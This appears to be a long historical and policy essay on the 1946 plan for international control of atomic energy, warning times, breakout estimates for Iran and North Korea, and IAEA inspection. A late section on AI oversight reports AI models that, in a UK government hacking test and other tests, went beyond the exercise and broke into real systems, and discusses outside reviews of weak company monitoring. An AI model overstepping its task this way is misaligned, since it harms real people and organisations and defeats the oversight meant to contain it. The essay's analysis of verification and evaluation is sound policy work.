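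The plan was weakest in the period before the balance existed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. A Soviet reader could see a disadvantage in the same passage, because the Soviet Union would be opening its mines to an international body years before it had a plant of its own to fall back on.

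### Who would get the electricity

The siting rule also affected power supplies, because it allocated production reactors among countries on strategic grounds, and the board expected these reactors to supply about half of all atomic power. Within those limits, the host government could choose a site that suited its economy. The Authority would deliver electricity at the plant's bus bar, the conductor that collects the generators' output, or it might supply steam for the host to generate its own. Either way, it would leave the host country to decide who got the power. None of this was possible yet because the Hanford reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first jobs would be to design hotter ones.

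The board suggested competitive bidding for licensed power reactors. A country with plenty of coal or falling water would bid little, while one with expensive power would bid more, up to the cost of its next best source. Reactors would then go where they saved the most money. But a poor country that badly needed electricity could still lose the auction, and the board offered no remedy for this.

The British physicist Patrick Blackett thought the Soviet Union had special reason to worry because, unlike the United States, it had much to gain from atomic power. He argued that an authority with such powers might seriously interfere with its development, according to a review of his book in The Spectator (1948). The board's safeguards for host countries only partly addressed this concern, because a government could decide how to distribute the electricity from a plant but could not decide to have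 the plant.

### What the board left open

The board thought it would be premature to settle questions of policy and organisation, because other countries would have to help answer them. It was probably right about the politics, but it left many questions open.

Someone would have to decide how much to pay the owners of the uranium deposits that the Authority took over. The world's mines could produce more uranium than the Authority would need at first, so it would also have to choose which mines to work, and the idle ones would bring their regions no wages. The board wanted countries to contribute and benefit fairly, but it gave no budget or formula for sharing the costs. It also didn't say how the Authority should set prices for fuel and by-product power, or which countries should get the first power reactors.

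The board wanted to recruit staff from many countries without lowering their quality. These aims would have conflicted at first, since nearly everyone who had run a large atomic plant was American. In June 1948 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called the American plan a scheme for an international trust under United States control, in which American monopolies would give the orders, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). This was partly propaganda, and the board had proposed a public body, not a private trust. But an owner with a worldwide monopoly needs to be accountable to someone, and the board offered little on how to arrange that.

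The board suggested that the Security Council or another United Nations body oversee the Authority, much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. The comparison is weak because Congress can cut an agency's funding or change the law governing it by majority vote, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a decision to discipline the Authority. The board did not say whether the Council would control the Authority's budget.

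It was also unclear how the Authority could withdraw a licence if a new discovery made a safe activity dangerous. The lease would have helped, because the Authority could have stopped supplying fuel and demanded back what it owned. A promise of compensation or replacement power might have made governments more willing to comply, but the board proposed neither.

### Baruch's change to the mines

Oppenheimer told Hancock that control would be easier because nobody outside the United States had a vested interest in atomic energy. But the mining companies had an interest in ore, and they sought out Baruch. One executive warned him that international management would upset wages and be very hard to carry out. Searls, the mining engineer in Baruch's delegation, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium. Hancock added that a country would never surrender an important mine that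 produced uranium only as a by-product. He wanted more inspection rather than ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

Baruch sided with his own team and, in his speech to the commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed to bring raw materials under the Authority's "dominion", with forms of control that would vary from one deposit to another. He kept international management of the plants that made dangerous quantities of fissile material. Under a later American memorandum, the Authority would have complete ownership of the uranium and thorium that mines produced, but mining would remain under national control. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have wanted to protect private industry, limit the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and avoid looking like a messenger for somebody else's report.

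The United Nations commission took the same approach. In December 1946 it found that the Authority did not need to own mines or ore still in the ground, and proposed controls that would begin when miners removed the ore. In September 1947 it said the Authority would own nuclear materials and dangerous plants in trust for all member states, and it wanted the treaty to settle how to distribute plants and stockpiles.

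Allowing national uranium mines made the plan easier for mining countries to accept, and was probably unavoidable where uranium was a by-product. But a national uranium mine would no longer be a violation in itself, so the Authority's staff would have to audit lawful mines for missing ore.

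## Setting danger signals and calculating warning time

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* required any adequate plan to provide "danger signals" that would "flash early enough" for other nations to respond, alone or together. A danger signal is an act that outsiders can see and that shows a violation by itself, so nobody has to prove what the violator intended. The warning time is the interval between a visible violation and a usable weapon. Baruch gave up one danger signal when he let nations keep their uranium mines.

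### Making the operation itself illegal

Under a treaty that allowed peaceful mining, an inspector who found a uranium mine would still have had to follow the ore and work out what the mine's owners meant to do with it. The board wanted to make uranium mining itself illegal unless the Authority did it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a violation a "red light". Opening a mine without the Authority would be one, whatever happened to the ore. Many countries' laws on machine guns work in much the same way, since police who find one do not have to show that the owner was planning a robbery.

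The board applied the same rule to enrichment plants, thorium stockpiles and reactors that made plutonium. A government that built such a reactor would be in violation even if it wanted only electricity, and other governments could act before any plutonium went missing. Interfering with one of the Authority's own plants would be an equally clear danger signal.

The board wanted signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because of "psychological factors in public opinion". It did not elaborate, but it was presumably thinking of public support for a response. Voters would probably not support a dangerous response to a 1% discrepancy in a refinery's accounts, but they would need little explanation if soldiers expelled an international staff from an enrichment plant.

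The board conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a government could camouflage an illegal plant or put it somewhere remote, and that thoroughly inspecting a whole country's industry would be an unbearable burden. But it thought that a programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult steps, from mining to bomb-making, that the effort as a whole "should be impossible to hide".

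The more stages a secret programme has, the more chances there are to detect it. If a programme has five stages, each with an independent 70% chance of staying hidden, the probability that the whole programme stays hidden is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that is good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding others. A government that steals or buys enriched uranium can also skip several stages.

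The board was probably too confident about this. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and neither Germany nor Japan seems to have understood what they were doing, although Soviet spies did. Hiding a programme from the Authority would have been harder, because the Manhattan Project took place in wartime, with no foreign geologists in the country. The argument also depended on enrichment plants staying as large as those at Oak Ridge. The board thought they probably would, but admitted that this was "not a law of nature".

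### The delays the board relied on

The board and the scientists who issued the April 1946 statement on denaturing estimated how long several kinds of violation would take.

| Violation | Estimated delay | What the violator would have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing the Authority's plants | A year or more | Enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war |
| Taking the fuel from one licensed power reactor | Two or three years | A small number of weapons |
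| Building a separation plant and using it on denatured material | One to three years | Material for a significant number of bombs |
| Using a separation plant that is ready to run | Some months | The start of significant bomb production |

The delays in the table are hard to compare because they are times to different outcomes. The year after a seizure is the time needed to build an arsenal, and the first bomb would come sooner. That difference mattered less to people who had just fought a world war and expected the next one to be long. But a government with one or two bombs can threaten a neighbour's capital, and most later analysts have measured the time to the first weapon.

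The estimates also run from the start of the violation, whereas other governments can respond only once they notice it. If a violation takes time T to produce a weapon and others need time D to detect it, the warning time is:

W = T − D

For a seizure, D is practically zero, because the Authority's staff would report it at once. Reactor fuel would take longer to turn into weapons, but its removal might also take longer to notice. The board expected frequent visits by the Authority's engineers to keep that delay short, but it did not say how frequent.

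### Conversion times and inspection intervals

The IAEA later had to assign numbers to both terms in this subtraction. For T it uses the "conversion time", the time needed to turn a material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. To limit D, it sets timeliness goals, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines as target detection times for each category of material. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the right-hand column gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals.

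| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Metallic plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Compounds of these materials, fresh fuel containing plutonium, and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

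The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the government has already built the necessary workshops, practised on substitute metals and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

Even so, the inspection intervals are long. A government that removed highly enriched metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. In every other row of the table, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time, so an inspectorate could meet all its goals and still give no warning. Warning time is usually longer than this because cameras and seals may reveal the removal sooner and very few governments have everything else ready, but it is still far short of the year that the board wanted.

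### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Since the 1990s, governments have worried most about a country that lawfully owns an enrichment plant and decides to use it for weapons. Conversion times do not cover this case, so analysts calculate the "breakout time", which is how long the country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They usually assume that one bomb requires 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's "significant quantity". Breakout time does not include building the bomb, which could add months or more than a year.

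Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work the country still has to do and how fast its centrifuges can do it. Centrifuges are spinning cylinders that separate the two isotopes of uranium by weight, and they have replaced the diffusion method used at Oak Ridge. Engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU):

breakout time = work still needed (SWU) ÷ capacity (SWU per year)

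In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western negotiators estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year. The agreement left Iran with 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type. It limited enrichment to 3.67% and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to about 200 kg.

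A rough calculation shows how these limits gave a warning time of one year. If each old centrifuge does about 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The table assumes tails of 0.3% and a product enriched to 90%.

| Starting material | Work for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | About 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 200 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | About 4,450 SWU | 12 months |
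| Uranium already at 60% | About 130 SWU | 10 days |

A stock of uranium at 60% is serious because about 98% of the enrichment work is already done. As the last row shows, the same centrifuges would need ten days instead of a year. Rearranging the pipes in a real plant would add some time.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. It also installed many faster centrifuges. In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches the figure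 of ten weapons in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

Iran did almost all of this in plants that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to own. After an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, governments spent years arguing about what the plant was for. The board's rule would have made that argument unnecessary by barring every nation from building an enrichment plant.

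### What inspectors could verify after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the attack. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that month that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel and the United States were acting mainly on what Iran could do quickly, rather than on the kind of danger signal the board had in mind.

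The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also ended most of the inspections. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that were not attacked, but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026, the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*).

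A second war began on 28 February, and nuclear sites were attacked again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Shafaq News reported in June that three months of fighting had changed little in the agency's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear programme.

| Site or material | What the IAEA could verify |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected on 12–15 September, the only site inspected that quarter |
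| Enrichment plants bombed in June 2025 | No access since the attacks |
| 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60% | No check for about seventeen months, although the guidelines call for one every month |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never inspected |

The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

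The strikes made T longer by wrecking centrifuges but also made D longer, so their effect on warning time is uncertain. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a breakout time with much confidence, because that requires knowing the size of the stock and the number of working centrifuges. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the stock survived, according to Dawn. If so, a hidden plant with a tenth of the capacity allowed in 2015 could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in a little over three months.

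Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is an ambiguous signal. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call it "stonewalling" and point out that the agency sees no technical obstacle to a visit. The Associated Press reported that Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. A government hiding a weapons project would keep inspectors out, but so might one fearing that their findings would help an attacker choose targets.

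### Iklé's question

The board gave much more thought to detecting a violation than to what would follow. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the American government's arms control agency, addressed the aftermath in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider audience in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

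*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's argument. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain and would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. The injured country might also care more about other policies than about punishing something already done.

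Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A "restorative" response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming the weapons work it had given up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before. He thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent, and described the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

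A little algebra makes the point. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if others find out. On average, cheating pays when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the other nations only restore the balance, the cheater's loss, L, is zero, and it can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain. If the chance of detection, p, is 90%, the loss must exceed a ninth of the gain to deter cheating.

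The board described a restorative response. It wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that clear signals would give the United States time to "prepare for atomic warfare" if it took over the plants on its own soil. By Iklé's reasoning, this would hardly punish anyone. The board could have answered that it had tried to make G small instead, by planning to spread the plants among nations.

Iklé thought governments could deter cheating only by showing in advance that they would accept higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race, and he doubted they would.

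Forty years later, governments had set up inspectorates and given the Security Council a formal role in enforcement, and Roberts was somewhat more hopeful. But he noticed that when many countries sign a treaty, one member's cheating may not endanger most of the others. Iklé, who was thinking mainly of the two superpowers, had not dealt with this difficulty. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Governments that do not want to act can also dispute the evidence, and Roberts thought American officials had made this easier by presenting weak cases in the past.

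### North Korea's long warning

North Korea's case tests the board's belief that a year's warning would be enough, because other governments had much more warning than that. North Korea joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

| Date | What North Korea did | How others responded |
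|---|---|---|
| February–March 1993 | Refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty | The Security Council asked it to reconsider |
| May–June 1994 | Unloaded its reactor's fuel without letting inspectors determine its history | The United States prepared sanctions and considered an attack, then agreed a freeze in October |
| December 2002–January 2003 | Removed the agency's seals, expelled its inspectors and left the treaty | The Security Council expressed concern, and six-country talks began in August 2003 |
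| February 2005 | Declared that it had nuclear weapons and suspended its part in the talks | The talks resumed in late July |
| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear device | The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later |

Almost four years passed between the expulsion of the inspectors and the test. The expulsion was about as clear, simple and vivid as a signal can be, and everyone knew that the unloaded fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Governments held back for other reasons. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, China feared a war or a collapse on its border, and the United States was about to invade Iraq.

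The response in 1994 was better, because the freeze stopped the reactor and the reprocessing plant for eight years. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the freeze for the United States, thought sanctions had been instrumental in getting North Korea to agree. But the freeze left the used fuel in the country, and North Korea reprocessed it soon after the inspectors left. The board would not have allowed North Korea a reprocessing plant at all, so a violation would have started at a much earlier stage and given even more warning. The extra time might not have helped, since the governments concerned did not use the time they had.

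A year can be enough for the restorative response. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, and four months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. He could make that decision alone, it concerned his own country's weapons, and the Soviet Union threatened his country directly. Stopping North Korea would have required several governments to agree on a course that might have started a war, and for most of them acting was a more immediate danger than North Korea's bombs.

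## Keeping the control body at the technical frontier

Governments could at least interpret North Korea's actions, because everyone knew what reprocessing was for. The board also worried about violations that nobody would recognise, such as a new way to enrich uranium in a small building. It therefore wanted the Authority to have its own laboratories and to be the only body in the world allowed to research atomic explosives.

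### Why the Authority would do research

Inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a control agency had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. The board had discussed inspection with a War Department committee under Manson Benedict, the separation expert who later signed the April statement on denaturing.

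The Authority would also use research to learn where the line between safe and dangerous activities belonged, since the board expected the line to move. If another material turned out to be usable in weapons, the board wanted the Authority to find out first and extend the controls to cover it.

Weapons research was the hardest case. The board thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and dangerous because nobody would then know what a violator might be able to build. Leaving the work to national laboratories would bring back the rivalry that the plan was supposed to end, so the board proposed that the Authority do the research. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that this research might have peaceful by-products, but justifies it mainly by the Authority's need to remain "the best informed agency".

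Denaturing illustrates what the board had in mind. Engineers who knew only reactors could not have established whether denatured plutonium would explode. The United States eventually tried reactor-grade plutonium in an underground test. The board's chapter on the Authority's functions does not mention test explosions, though the Authority probably could not have stayed ahead for long without them.

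*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also said that policing alone "would neither attract nor hold" the scientists the job required.

Baruch kept this part of the plan even though he gave up ownership of the mines. In *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed that the Authority have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly because this would give it power in addition to its legal authority.

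### Which surprises the board expected

A short chapter on the state of scientific knowledge narrows down what the Authority would have had to watch for. The board thought the public had gone from one mistake to another, first believing that the bomb depended on a few fixed secrets, and then that the field was changing too fast for any rules to last. One high official had reportedly predicted that atomic energy would soon come from clay.

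The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that physicists understood nuclear reactions well and that new discoveries would mostly add to this knowledge, not overturn it. It saw "firm anchor points" for a system of control, evidently including the need for uranium and the vast industrial effort that a bomb required. It expected most surprises to come from engineering, including cheaper and simpler ways to produce fissile material.

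But if production became cheap enough, control could no longer rely on the need for a vast industrial effort. This happened with enrichment. American engineers had tried gas centrifuges during the war and dropped them. In the early 1950s a group of captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including the engineer Gernot Zippe, developed a much simpler machine. American officials learned about it only after Zippe's release in 1956.

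The board had hoped the Authority's staff would notice a secret enrichment plant by its demand for electricity. The table uses typical figures for each method and the earlier estimate of 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for each SWU | About 2,400 kWh | About 50 kWh |
| Average demand, one significant quantity a year | 1.5 MW | 0.03 MW |
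| Average demand, twenty significant quantities a year | 30 MW | 0.6 MW |

A power engineer might notice an unexplained load of 30 MW, but a load of 0.6 MW could be any small factory. If the Soviet Union had joined, an Authority with its own enrichment laboratories would probably have heard about the new machine years before the Americans did. This is strong evidence for the board's argument. But the Authority might also have invented the machine itself, and its staff would then have known how to build an easily hidden enrichment plant.

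### The cost of knowing first

The Authority's scientists would have come from many countries, and most would eventually have gone home. Some of them would have known the latest ways to make a bomb. The board's chapter on organisation includes no rule to deal with this.

Oversight would have made the problem worse. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board wanted nations to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's activities and thought it unwise to exclude outside experts from dangerous work. This openness would have helped keep the Authority honest, but a government planning to leave the treaty could have learned a great deal about weapons before it left. If the Authority had kept its explosives research secret, governments would have had to take its word for the results.

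Governments would have had trouble checking the Authority's discoveries about explosives, because no national laboratory could lawfully repeat the experiments. A government about to lose its power reactors because of such a discovery could not have gathered its own evidence.

The Authority would also have had interests of its own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave it a "dual purpose" of promoting atomic energy and maintaining security. Its reactor engineers might therefore play down dangers, while its weapons scientists might exaggerate them because their budget would depend on having new dangers to study.

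The board's safeguards included oversight by a United Nations body, an international staff, and plants and laboratories spread across many countries. The board wanted the Authority to encourage research in universities and companies on everything except explosives, and to leave isotope production to nations where possible so that the Authority did not grow too large. These measures would probably have worked quite well for reactors, because outside scientists could have challenged the Authority's findings, but they would have done much less for explosives.

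### An agency that borrows its expertise

The IAEA both promotes and inspects atomic energy, but it does no weapons research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire weapons, so they cannot share bomb designs with an international staff. When the agency needs to judge evidence about weapons, it relies on specialists from countries that have them.

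The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on its members for much of its technical work. It has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but also sends samples to national laboratories. Governments' support programmes develop much of its inspection equipment. Most of its professional staff leave after about seven years and take their experience with them.

The agency often needs national intelligence to find secret plants. In February 1993, American officials showed its governing board satellite photographs of the suspected North Korean waste sites. Such intelligence can be wrong or dishonest, so the agency has to be able to judge it. In March 2003, the agency told the Security Council that documents it had received from the United States about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff found this by checking names and dates, which took no knowledge of weapons.

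### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq had exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement twelve years earlier. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared uranium at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not routinely enter.

Their main method used calutrons, machines that send electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of a lighter atom more sharply. The radius of the path is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass:

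r₂₃₈ / r₂₃₅ = √(238 / 235) ≈ 1.0064

If the atoms travel in a half-circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two isotopes land about 15 mm apart, and separate containers can collect them. Oak Ridge used calutrons during the war. The United States shut most of them down afterwards because diffusion was cheaper, and it declassified much of the technology. Iraqi engineers drew on the published reports.

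In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors broad rights to search. A defector told American officials about Iraq's enrichment work, and satellite photographs showed large metal discs that specialists recognised as calutron parts. On 28 June inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme on 7 July.

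This only partly supports the board's argument about research. Calutron technology was 45 years old, so the inspectors had not missed a new invention. The United States had built the original machines and had the best weapons laboratories in the world, yet its intelligence agencies also overlooked the programme, partly because they thought nobody would choose such an outdated method. The inspectors' main problem was that they lacked the right to look. Once they had that right, expertise became valuable because somebody had to recognise the discs.

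The reforms dealt mostly with access. In 1992 the agency's governing board reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which governments report more and admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Governments must declare research on enrichment and reprocessing even if it uses no nuclear material, and inspectors can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency also began systematically using satellite images and information from governments.

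South Korea's case offers some evidence that this works for newer methods. In August 2004, six months after its protocol came into force, the country disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. More than 140 countries have a protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its own in February 2021.

### What outside evaluators of AI can find

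In AI, the best-informed organisations are the companies that build the models, but outside bodies can still make discoveries. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

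Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI published its findings in August, and Anthropic investigated further. To find the problem, UK AISI needed only a suitable copy of the model and staff who knew how to test it.

Other problems show up only in company records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The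 outside review therefore helped uncover a case before METR had read the material, but METR could not have searched those transcripts without the company's help.

METR's reviews have depended heavily on what Anthropic let it see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

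Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had no raw data, but they read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

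Two weeks later METR published a second review, this time of the risks from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had given METR extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then the models were almost four months old. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes to company policy.

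### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI companies, announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

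Private laboratories were the first to learn that part of what people had considered safe was vulnerable. They told the American government, consulted it about what to disclose, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the laboratories knew before they told anyone.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use. Outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The AES result is harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs an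 expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public cannot check the December findings in either way, because the companies are not publishing their methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their research much as the board had defended work on explosives. They argued that early testing gives defenders time, and that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is fairly strong here because two companies had found such weaknesses separately. But it does not settle who should be warned first. An international authority would have owed the warning to all its members, including any that wanted to exploit the weaknesses before others could repair them.

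### Proposals for an international AI laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, discusses an "AI Safety Project". It would be modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. The project would have its own engineers and computing power but would get advanced models from AI companies. Its researchers would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, and the companies could continue their own work.

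Ho and colleagues raise two serious objections to the project. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how engineers build the models and can influence the work. Companies might also refuse access because visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Joint appointments would help with the first problem. For the second, Ho and colleagues suggest dividing up sensitive information and limiting access to what each kind of research needs. Many tests don't require the model's internal parameters, and researchers who need them may be able to use an older model. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but a laboratory that studied older models would not be the first to know about new dangers.

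Ho and colleagues' "Frontier AI Collaborative" is closer to the Authority, which they cite as a precedent. It would develop or acquire advanced systems and share access among its members. Its experts could study threats before similar systems became widespread. But a system powerful enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself, and a broad membership would make the system harder to contain. Ho and colleagues were unsure whether such a body could work.

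*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies eventually train the most advanced models together at heavily guarded sites. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or single countries. A few sites are easier to guard than many, but they would be extremely attractive targets. By his account, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The partnership would also exclude rivals such as China, at least at first. The board would probably have objected that this moved the rivalry from companies to blocs of countries.

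Cost may determine what kind of laboratory is possible. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 GW of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. A laboratory with CERN's budget could not train such models and would depend on the companies that train them for access, much as the IAEA depends on its members for expertise.

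After Iraq, the IAEA's members gave it better rights of access but no weapons laboratory. An AI inspectorate could likewise have the right to see transcripts, to get copies of models without safeguards, and to publish without a company's veto. This would cost far less than an international laboratory and would not create another place from which dangerous models could leak. But access to released models would not have been enough to catch the cryptographic weaknesses early. Inspectors would have needed to test the models while the companies were still developing them, and to have cryptographers who could understand the results.

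## How peaceful programmes brought states close to a weapon

Under the board's plan, no nation would have owned an enrichment plant, a reactor for making plutonium or a plant for extracting it. By 1970 a treaty instead let countries without nuclear weapons own all three, as long as they admitted inspectors and did not build a bomb.

### From international ownership to national rights

President Eisenhower began the change with his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs by then, so American secrecy protected much less than it had in 1946. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. His proposal kept the board's idea of an international stockpile but dropped its ban on national plants. The agency became the IAEA,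 but it never held much uranium because governments preferred to deal directly with one another.

In 1954 Congress relaxed the American law against nuclear cooperation. The United States soon had agreements with dozens of countries and declassified a great deal of information. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from several countries described their reactors and the chemistry of reprocessing. The board would have classed many of the exported research reactors as safe but kept reprocessing for the Authority.

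India combined the two. Canada supplied a research reactor called Cirus, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. The reactor ran on natural uranium at 40 MW. By the rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it could make 8 kg in about 200 days at full power. India built its own reprocessing plant in the 1960s, using a method that American scientists had published. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and when it exploded a device in May 1974, it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

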